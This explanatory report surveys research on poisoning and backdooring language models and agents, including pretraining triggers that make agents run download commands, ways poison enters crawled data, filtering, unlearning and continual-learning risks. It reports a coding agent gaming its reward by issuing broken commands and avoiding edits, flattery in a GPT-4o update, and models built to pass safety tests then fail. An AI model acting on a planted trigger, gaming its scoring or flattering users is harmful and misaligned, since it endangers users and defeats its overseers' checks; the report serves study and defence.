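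As in the earlier studies, the attacker could only add text to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of it. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion weights. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the poisoned text again came to 100 million tokens. The post-training data was all clean and included examples of command-line work, preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and practice tasks with automatic rewards.

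Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. The everyday trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on one of that company's computers without any help from the attacker. The rare trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and ran the agents on each prompt 32 times.

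| Model size (weights) | Everyday trigger, any of 32 attempts | Everyday trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, are the shares of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in real use will encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a single request, the figures are 50.9% and 1.8%, which appear in the paper's appendix. All four figures are averages over three training runs, and the runs varied a lot. With the rare trigger, the largest model's result on the 32-attempt measure ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

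Some prompts were much more dangerous than others. In one run, the largest model produced the command in 3.96% of single attempts with the rare trigger. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the model would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.9604³²). It did so on only 20%, and on those prompts it produced the command in roughly one attempt out of five.

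Post-training did almost nothing to remove the everyday backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after the training examples, 91.3% after the preferences and 92.7% after the practice tasks. Ordinary testing would not have revealed it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger.

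The style of the poisoned text made a large difference. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others were ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the everyday trigger and the largest model, the prose gave 92.7% and the conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief that later training on how to use commands doesn't correct. Prose is also harder for a filter to recognise.

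In a smaller set of runs, the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens across 2,500 documents. The largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts, or in 0.07% of single attempts. This result came from one training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. The 1.4% figure is therefore evidence that some trace of the backdoor can remain with this little poison, but it isn't a reliable measure of the backdoor's strength.

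The 92% success rate and the 0.0005% dose appear in the same sentence of the paper's abstract, but they come from different attacks. The 92% comes from the everyday trigger at the full dose, and the low-dose result comes from the rare trigger. When Hu and colleagues tried the everyday trigger with 2,500 documents or fewer, none of the finished agents produced the command at any of the three model sizes.

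### A fixed count or a fixed percentage?

If an attack always needs 0.1% of the training text, an attacker has to write more as the dataset grows, and the poison becomes harder to hide. If an attack needs 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset, a larger dataset helps the attacker, because the work stays the same while more pages could carry the poison. The table compares the two cases using the average document length in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

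| Size of training set | Amount of text in 0.1% of it | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | 0.0035% |
| 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.00042% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 0.0000042% |

The last row goes well beyond the experiments, the largest of which used 260 billion tokens.

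Souly and colleagues provide the only strong evidence for a fixed count, because they varied the dataset size while holding the number of poisoned documents constant. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and their results fit either a fixed count or a fixed percentage. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues have the same limitation.

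Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a share of the data also affects how worrying the Wikipedia estimate is. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker might alter by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one training set, and concluded that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the whole. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a newer dataset, which reduces the result to about 0.004%. That would be far too little for an attack that required 0.1% of the data, but far more than enough for one that required 250 documents, since 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles.

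Hu and colleagues also ran side experiments in which the dataset grew with the model, and these don't support a universal threshold of 250 documents. That number produced no successes in five runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage predicts that pattern, but each figure comes from one run, and chance could explain much of it.

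Counting documents can also mislead because documents differ in length. Those in the low-dose experiments by Hu and colleagues averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Comparing runs with similar amounts of poisoned text is fairer. Souly and colleagues reliably got models to produce gibberish with 420,000 poisoned tokens, while Hu and colleagues used 500,000 and got their intended command on 1.4% of prompts. The amount required therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, and may be roughly constant for simple behaviours but not small for complicated ones.

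### Do the results apply to commercial models?

These researchers pretrained models with no more than 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor, and the trend showed no sign of levelling off at 4 billion weights. They expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to check.

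Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different behaviour. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean post-training. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, the preference rose by 18.6 points and 7.4 remained. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size except in prompt stealing, where larger models were more vulnerable.

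These trends may differ because of what post-training covers. Training a model to answer ordinary questions gives many opportunities to correct a slanted opinion about aircraft makers, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore a trigger that its developers don't know about. This is a guess that nobody has tested by planting both behaviours in the same models. For now, there is no good basis for assuming that larger models are generally safer or more vulnerable.

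The planted behaviours were also simple. The agent's command was essentially the same text every time, and its rare trigger barely varied either. Hu and colleagues note that they have not shown whether a model can learn to add a subtle security flaw suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be more useful to an attacker and harder to notice.

### Would the documents get into the training data?

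Zhang et al., Souly et al. and Hu et al. all put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them through web crawling and the developer's filters. Graf et al. estimated the chance that public comments on web pages would get through, by replacing existing comments in their own copies of real crawled pages.

Researchers scanned 181,857 web pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced the comments with poisoned text, 71.9% of it remained after software extracted each page's main text. About 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, the chance that text aimed at a randomly chosen page would end up in the training data.

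Graf and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. They consider this possible with automated posting. Posting on that scale would be conspicuous, however, and site owners may have protections against automated accounts that the researchers could not see in the stored pages. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than Dolma 3's. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they would not work for this attack because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

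The 0.13% estimate makes a small attack plausible and a large one much less so. At that rate, the 50,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used in some runs would require tens of millions of pages, and their full dose of 0.1% would require far more.

### The Pravda network

There is little evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to alter the pictures. The only match was a domain owned by a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. Hidden backdoors would be harder to find than altered pictures, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

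The best-known possible case of bad data changing models is open propaganda from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Gizmodo reported that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

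NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of their answers and gave no real answer in 18%. All ten repeated at least some of the stories, and seven cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

Those citations suggest that the chatbots found many of the claims by searching the web while answering. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data". Some news coverage described the articles as part of the models, but the audit did not test whether they were.

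Other researchers, who ran a small audit that they describe as preliminary and narrow, attribute results like NewsGuard's to gaps in what search engines can find. When reliable outlets have hardly covered a subject, a propaganda site may be one of the few sources that mention it, and the chatbot relies on what it finds. The researchers recommend publishing more trustworthy material on neglected subjects and warn against exaggerating how far hostile actors can manipulate AI.

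The two explanations are partly compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it sets out to. They differ mainly in how often an ordinary user is likely to be affected. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have promoted, so 33% is a rate for especially risky subjects and probably much higher than the rate for everyday news questions. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help show whether the models had also learned the claims in training, though they could have learned them from other sites.

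Material from the network's articles could enter training data, for example through Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one group of developers removed the network's domains from their model's training data because they believed the network's main purpose was to flood such data rather than to reach human readers. Removing the domains would not stop a chatbot with live web access from retrieving the same articles.

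## Can developers filter out or undo what a model should not learn?

Developers can prevent a model from learning much about a subject by deleting documents about it before training. In one experiment, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. Behaviour that someone has planted in a model is harder to remove because developers usually don't know what to look for. Later training on clean data has removed some experimental backdoors but left others almost unchanged.

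### Choosing sources and checking that they haven't changed

The simplest defence is to leave out websites with a bad record, as the TildeOpen developers did with the Pravda network. This only covers sites that somebody has already identified, and it misses text that strangers post on reputable sites, such as comments below a newspaper article, the route that Graf and colleagues studied. Training only on vetted publishers would avoid the problem but exclude most of the web's text. Hu and colleagues mention a milder option, preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight, but they didn't test it.

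A page can also change after someone has reviewed it. Image datasets that consist of links are especially vulnerable, since a new owner of an expired domain can replace the pictures. The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes at all. Whoever compiles the dataset publishes a hash with each link, and anyone who downloads it discards the images that don't match.

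Few compilers of large image datasets had published such hashes by 2023. Two older collections of face photographs included them, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them. Strict checking also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and recompress their images. Five months after LAION-400M was released, about 175 million of its 408 million images had changed, but researchers who sampled the affected domains found nothing malicious. A hash that tolerates resizing would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a replacement image that passes the check.

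Attackers can time their edits to Wikipedia's snapshots because the software copies articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Copying them in random order would remove that advantage with almost no extra work. If editors revert vandalism after ten minutes and the copying takes 24 hours, an attacker who has to guess the moment has about a 0.7% chance of getting the bad edit copied (10 minutes out of 1,440). Random order would not help against a subtle falsehood that stays up for weeks.

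Developers also delete duplicate documents, which stops someone from multiplying a page's influence by copying it to a thousand sites. Deduplication searches for copied text, so it does little against poison that is worded differently each time. For example, Hu and colleagues had a language model write their documents on 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, in up to 50 styles such as forum answers and manual pages.

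### Harmful data without an attacker

Checking that a page hasn't changed is useless if nobody reviewed it to begin with. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to nearly six billion images, included links to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, had gathered the links automatically from a crawl of the web, and no person had reviewed most of them, so the images got in without anyone planting them to corrupt a model.

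Thiel found many of the images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. Developers can run the same check before training, though it misses images that no authority has catalogued. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in 2024, but this didn't change image generators that had already trained on the old one. The finding doesn't show how much the images affected any particular generator, but possessing or distributing them is a serious harm in itself.

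### Filtering out a dangerous subject

Filters work best when developers can describe what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full dataset and others on filtered versions.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered documents in two stages. First, a program searched each document for specialist terms and passed any with fewer than two, which was about 90% of the total. A small language model then judged the rest, so that a harmless page about pathogens could stay. According to the project's blog post, the list had about 6,000 terms and the filter covered more than 400 million documents.

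For the main dataset, the researchers skipped the filter's second step and dropped every document with two or more terms from the word list, 8.42% of the total. They tried both versions on the smaller, higher-quality dataset used at the end of pretraining, where the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-step filter removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model can score 46% on the public version of this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model judges each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and common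 sense.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as many as models protected by post-training methods. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since outsiders usually can't retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Filtering gives no protection once the dangerous text is in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. A model with live web search could therefore still find what its developers had removed, although a person could run the same search without the model. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, so the results reveal little about whether a model could help with real laboratory work.

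A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on questions about this information from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which Anthropic reported as a 33% reduction. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model already scored close to what guessing would, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

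Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well in testing but filter poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was the best at sorting harmful from harmless documents that a model had written for the test. Running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so the researchers used it as a second step after a smaller classifier. Models trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, possibly because real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

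Deleting whole documents also loses the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects, and the filtering worked better as models grew. Medicine is a broad and easily recognised subject, so these figures may not apply to a narrow one such as weapons.

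Some companies already filter their data this way. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for an open-weights model. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such filters work. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

### Why filters miss ordinary-looking poison

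None of these three experiments tested filtering against poisoning. A filter for weapons text looks for a topic, and a filter for toxic text looks for things like slurs, threats and sexual content. A poisoned document may contain none of these. In one document that Hu and colleagues wrote, a programmer describes a routine software fix and mentions in passing that a certain file path now triggers a download command. The path contained no odd characters for a filter to flag.

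Gibberish is probably easier to catch. In the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 random tokens. A filter that checks whether text makes sense should reject many of these documents, though the researchers didn't test this.

A filter has little room for error when an attack needs few documents. If 250 are enough, an attacker must submit 2,500 to get past a filter that catches 90%, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. Filtering is still worth doing, because submitting more documents takes more work and makes it more likely that someone notices. But these numbers hold only if the filter misses documents at random, and an attacker who finds one style that passes can write every document in that style.

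Developers may be unable to filter out poisoned data even when they know how the poison works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up its preferences even though the text seems unrelated to them. A model that likes owls, for example, can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. Their poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It could also plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

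Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also examine the model's internal workings and audit it after training. Their attack relies on text written by a model, so it is most relevant to developers who train on chatbot output. It is not evidence that posting a few comments on web pages could have the same effect.

### When filtering removes too much

Stricter filters catch more bad text but also remove more good text, and some groups lose more of their text than others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a dataset that Google researchers had built from a web crawl, filtering out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove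 pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and many of those that Dodge and colleagues read were neither sexual nor offensive.

That filter is now old, and a classifier that processes whole passages can avoid its crudest mistakes. But classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other models, so they can repeat the labellers' prejudices. Tests of average ability are unlikely to reveal the loss if few questions involve the people whose writing was removed.

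Removing toxic text can also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could then suppress while the model was writing. After this correction, models trained on roughly 10% 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

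This experiment and *Deep Ignorance* removed different kinds of material, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small number of documents. They think it works less well for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many sources and may need to recognise in order to avoid. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation, since their filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions than unfiltered ones. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the models in all these experiments were small.

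The results by Li and colleagues are therefore a reason to keep some abusive text, provided that the developer corrects the model afterwards, but not to keep poisoned examples or instructions for making weapons. Training on more poisoned examples would strengthen a backdoor, and the developer wouldn't know what to correct.

### Training a backdoor away

The effects of poisoned data that gets past the filters may fade during later training. Souly and colleagues tested this with several backdoors, and Hu and colleagues put their poisoned agents through a full round of clean post-training.

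| Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to German, planted in pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps of ordinary pretraining | Fell slowly, but not to zero |
| Switching to German, planted in pretraining | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Near 0% |
| Switching to German, planted by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
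| Complying with harmful requests, planted early in fine-tuning | 100,000 ordinary examples | Near 0% |
| Running a download command, planted in pretraining with the everyday trigger | Full post-training for command-line work | 92.7% over 32 attempts |

Ordinary pretraining was the least efficient remedy for the German backdoor. In one experiment, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each equal drop took several times as much training as the last. Meanwhile, the model stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Souly and colleagues also mixed the poison into the data in three ways. All three produced nearly perfect backdoors that then faded at different speeds, and the researchers don't know why.

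The German questions worked much faster because they targeted the planted behaviour. The researchers knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German, so they trained it to answer in English even when the question was in German. They didn't need to include the trigger. A developer can do something similar for any behaviour that safety training already covers, such as complying with harmful requests. This may be why the backdoor for harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiments didn't survive. But few developers would think to train an agent not to download a program when it sees a particular company's name in a file path.

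Clean post-training made the agents' backdoor work more often. With the everyday trigger, the backdoor's average success rate over 32 attempts in the largest model was 30.2% after pretraining, and the first stage of post-training raised it to roughly its final level. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format for issuing commands, so it often failed to carry out what it had learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

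The results for the German backdoor may not apply to the 250-document gibberish backdoor, and Souly and colleagues caution that results from small models may be too optimistic. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

Developers can also search for backdoors directly. Souly and colleagues review several methods, each with a weakness. Scanning users' messages for strange strings raises false alarms because ordinary messages contain many of them. Rewording each message may break up a trigger that depends on exact wording, but it fails if the trigger is a topic or idea. Other methods work backwards from the model to reconstruct a likely trigger, or compare the model's internal activity with that of clean and backdoored models.

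The everyday trigger in the agent experiments, a file path containing "anthropic", would be hard to handle with the simplest of these methods. The path isn't strange, and rewording it would stop the agent from finding the file. Hu and colleagues tested no defence other than clean post-training, so it is unknown whether the more sophisticated methods would have found their backdoor.

They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A checker can block a suspicious download without anyone having to find the trigger that caused it. However, checking causes delays or repeated requests for a person's approval. It also doesn't stop a backdoor that produces only text, such as a recommendation for a worthless medicine.

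### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it no longer knows or does something. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity while harmless text leaves it unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and also kept the model from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do.

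Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but models trained on filtered data stayed as ignorant as before. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model on dangerous text and put the answer in the prompt. Teaching models false biology often raised their scores on questions that test dangerous knowledge. All these methods require the developer to know what the model should not know, so they are little help against an undiscovered backdoor.

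The most reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. The computing time this takes depends on how far back in training the developer has to go. For the largest agent in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, pretraining took about 1,700 processor-hours (4.5 days on 16 processors), and all of the post-training took about 100. If the bad data entered during post-training, the developer could return to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages in about 6% of the processor-hours that pretraining took.

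Returning to an earlier version worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI knew which update had caused the flattery. Poison in pretraining data may be scattered through the whole crawl, so every saved version except the earliest may have learned from some of it. The developer would have to find the poisoned documents before retraining, because training on the same data would plant the backdoor again.

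## What changes when a system keeps learning after release?

Developers run safety tests on one set of weights. If the system keeps learning, the results apply to an earlier version, and their value depends on how much has changed since. In late 2026 most large commercial models still had fixed weights after release and got new information through stored notes or web searches. Cursor, however, was updating its coding models from users' behaviour several times a day.

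### What an old safety test is still good for

The evidence about a released model may include benchmark scores, red-team reviews and an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of model weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is losing this certification, not the computing time.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after even one update. Two models can give identical answers and still react differently to the same training. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6, so the two models give the same answers. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the step adds a tenth of the other weight to each,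 the model with 2 and 3 will multiply by 7.36 (2.3 × 3.2), while the model with 1 and 6 will multiply by 9.76 (1.6 × 6.1).

The researchers also trained language models to be fragile, so that they would pass safety tests and then fail after one update on 32 harmless examples. On one set of harmful requests, a fragile model with 3 billion weights gave safe replies 95.4% of the time before the update and 8.5% afterwards. The ordinary version of the same model went from 97.5% to 97.3%. When the update used maths problems, which were unlike the examples used to make the model fragile, the fragile model still gave safe replies 92.3% of the time.

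Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces such fragile models. They prove that an old test can't guarantee how a model will behave after an update, but their results on ordinary models suggest that the test is still decent evidence after one small, harmless update. It is weaker evidence after hundreds of updates, which they did not test.

*RADE* (2026) proposes sending the same saved requests to consecutive versions of a system and measuring how often the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. If 12 of 1,000 requests change, the drift is 1.2%, and those 12 requests need inspection. The measure misses a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both count as answers.

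A system's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole configuration that people will use, including its stored memory.

### Memory, tested updates and live updates

Developers can let a system learn after release in roughly three ways, which leave very different amounts of time to catch a mistake.

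| Design | Delay before a bad lesson takes effect | Where a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with stored memory | Until a request retrieves the bad note, possibly seconds later | Before the system saves the note, if it asks for approval; later, by deleting the note |
| Periodic updates, tested before use | Hours to months | When choosing the training data, and between the tests and the release |
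| Live weight updates | As little as one answer | Only after the update, by pausing the learning or restoring an earlier version |

Periodic updates give people the most chances to intervene. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, trains dozens of candidate models a month for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it, and compares it with the existing model on real users. On Cursor's five-hour update cycle, a person would probably step in only if an automated test raised an alarm.

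Models that update their weights during use have mostly stayed in research. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, runs a small memory module beside a larger model. The module changes its own weights whenever it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Keeping the main model frozen may limit the damage if the module learns something bad, but a user could still receive a bad answer before anyone has checked the change.

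In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an architect of open AI systems at the company, says that people trust models partly because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. He sees a wider problem with models that keep learning, which could behave differently for different users. One user's good experience would then be a poor guide to another's.

### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

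The main technical obstacle is still that new training overwrites what a system learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data with the new, by limiting changes to important weights, or by adding small trainable layers to a frozen model. Transformer reports that added layers work for small updates but not for large changes in skill. Google's Nested Learning gives different parts of a network different update speeds. Its prototype, Hope, beat several other designs on language and reasoning tests, but Goodhart said the results didn't solve forgetting.

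Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In November, the preprint behind the self-editing result covered earlier, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), still described normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. The preprint's model improved on 490 unseen problems, which is promising but is not evidence that a model can keep improving for months.

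A better-documented research system is SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write notes on what followed from it. They trained a copy of the model on those notes, then asked it questions without showing it the passage. They used the notes that helped most as examples to train the model to write better ones.

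A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training. Training it directly on the passage raised the score only to 33.5%, while training it on its own early notes raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It scored 43.8% when trained on notes from 200 passages at once.

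SEAL's more famous result concerns visual puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few example grids. A model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised making these choices and 0% without any weight update. A 2026 column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes this as solving over 70% of the puzzles in the test set.

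The result is narrower than that description suggests. Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings, and the final test included only eight. They tried five updates for each puzzle, and 29 of the 40 updates (72.5%) succeeded.

SEAL also forgot earlier passages as the researchers added new ones, and its scores on them gradually fell. Testing each candidate update took 30 to 45 seconds, and every passage needed questions with known answers, which web pages don't come with. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but questions based on a false page would only test whether the model had learned the falsehood.

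Cursor's products are further along in practice. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) confirms that the company trains Tab on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scoring rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it.

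This rule helps explain why the new Tab made fewer suggestions and had a higher accept rate. If both reported changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing users fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Cursor converts users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into scores in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported small gains from comparing versions on real users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

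Composer also learned two bad habits without any attacker. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent could avoid a bad score on a hard task by issuing a broken one. Training made these commands more common until Cursor began counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits, and the company changed the scoring rule.

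Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because users who want to finish their work will object. The argument is persuasive for faults that annoy people, but users are a weaker check on faults they enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

### Could longer context replace weight updates?

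Some researchers think developers can avoid most of these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model more to read in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by 2026, had a window of about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes, but disagrees with, the argument that a model might learn a job without any change to its weights if it could keep six months of work in its context. Many employees need that long before they are much use to a company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform society even if they never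 learned continually.

Patel objects that what a model learns in context is lost unless it gets back into the weights. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to run models for users, and almost none of that work improves the models. A store of text that grew with every user would also become unmanageable, whereas training compresses experience into a fixed number of weights. He adds that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, citing a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts can get worse on long ones. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

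Whether a system can learn through its context or needs updates to its weights depends partly on whose experience it is supposed to use. A long context may be enough for an agent that has to learn one company's habits. If a developer wants thousands of customers' experience to improve a single model, it has to combine that experience somewhere, and the weights are the obvious place. A hostile customer could then affect everyone else who uses the model.

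Giving a model a longer context leaves its tested weights unchanged, but testing is still a problem. A developer who tests the model with an empty context learns little about how it will behave after reading six months of a company's email.

### Poisoned ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant false claims in a model by rating its replies. They trained open models with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them rated by a simulated attacker. The attacker could write prompts and rate the replies, but couldn't write the replies or access the training software.

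When the researchers made the model choose between a correct statement and a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist, it chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterwards. In another experiment, the model chose false financial news in 73% of tests when 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without the hostile ratings. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

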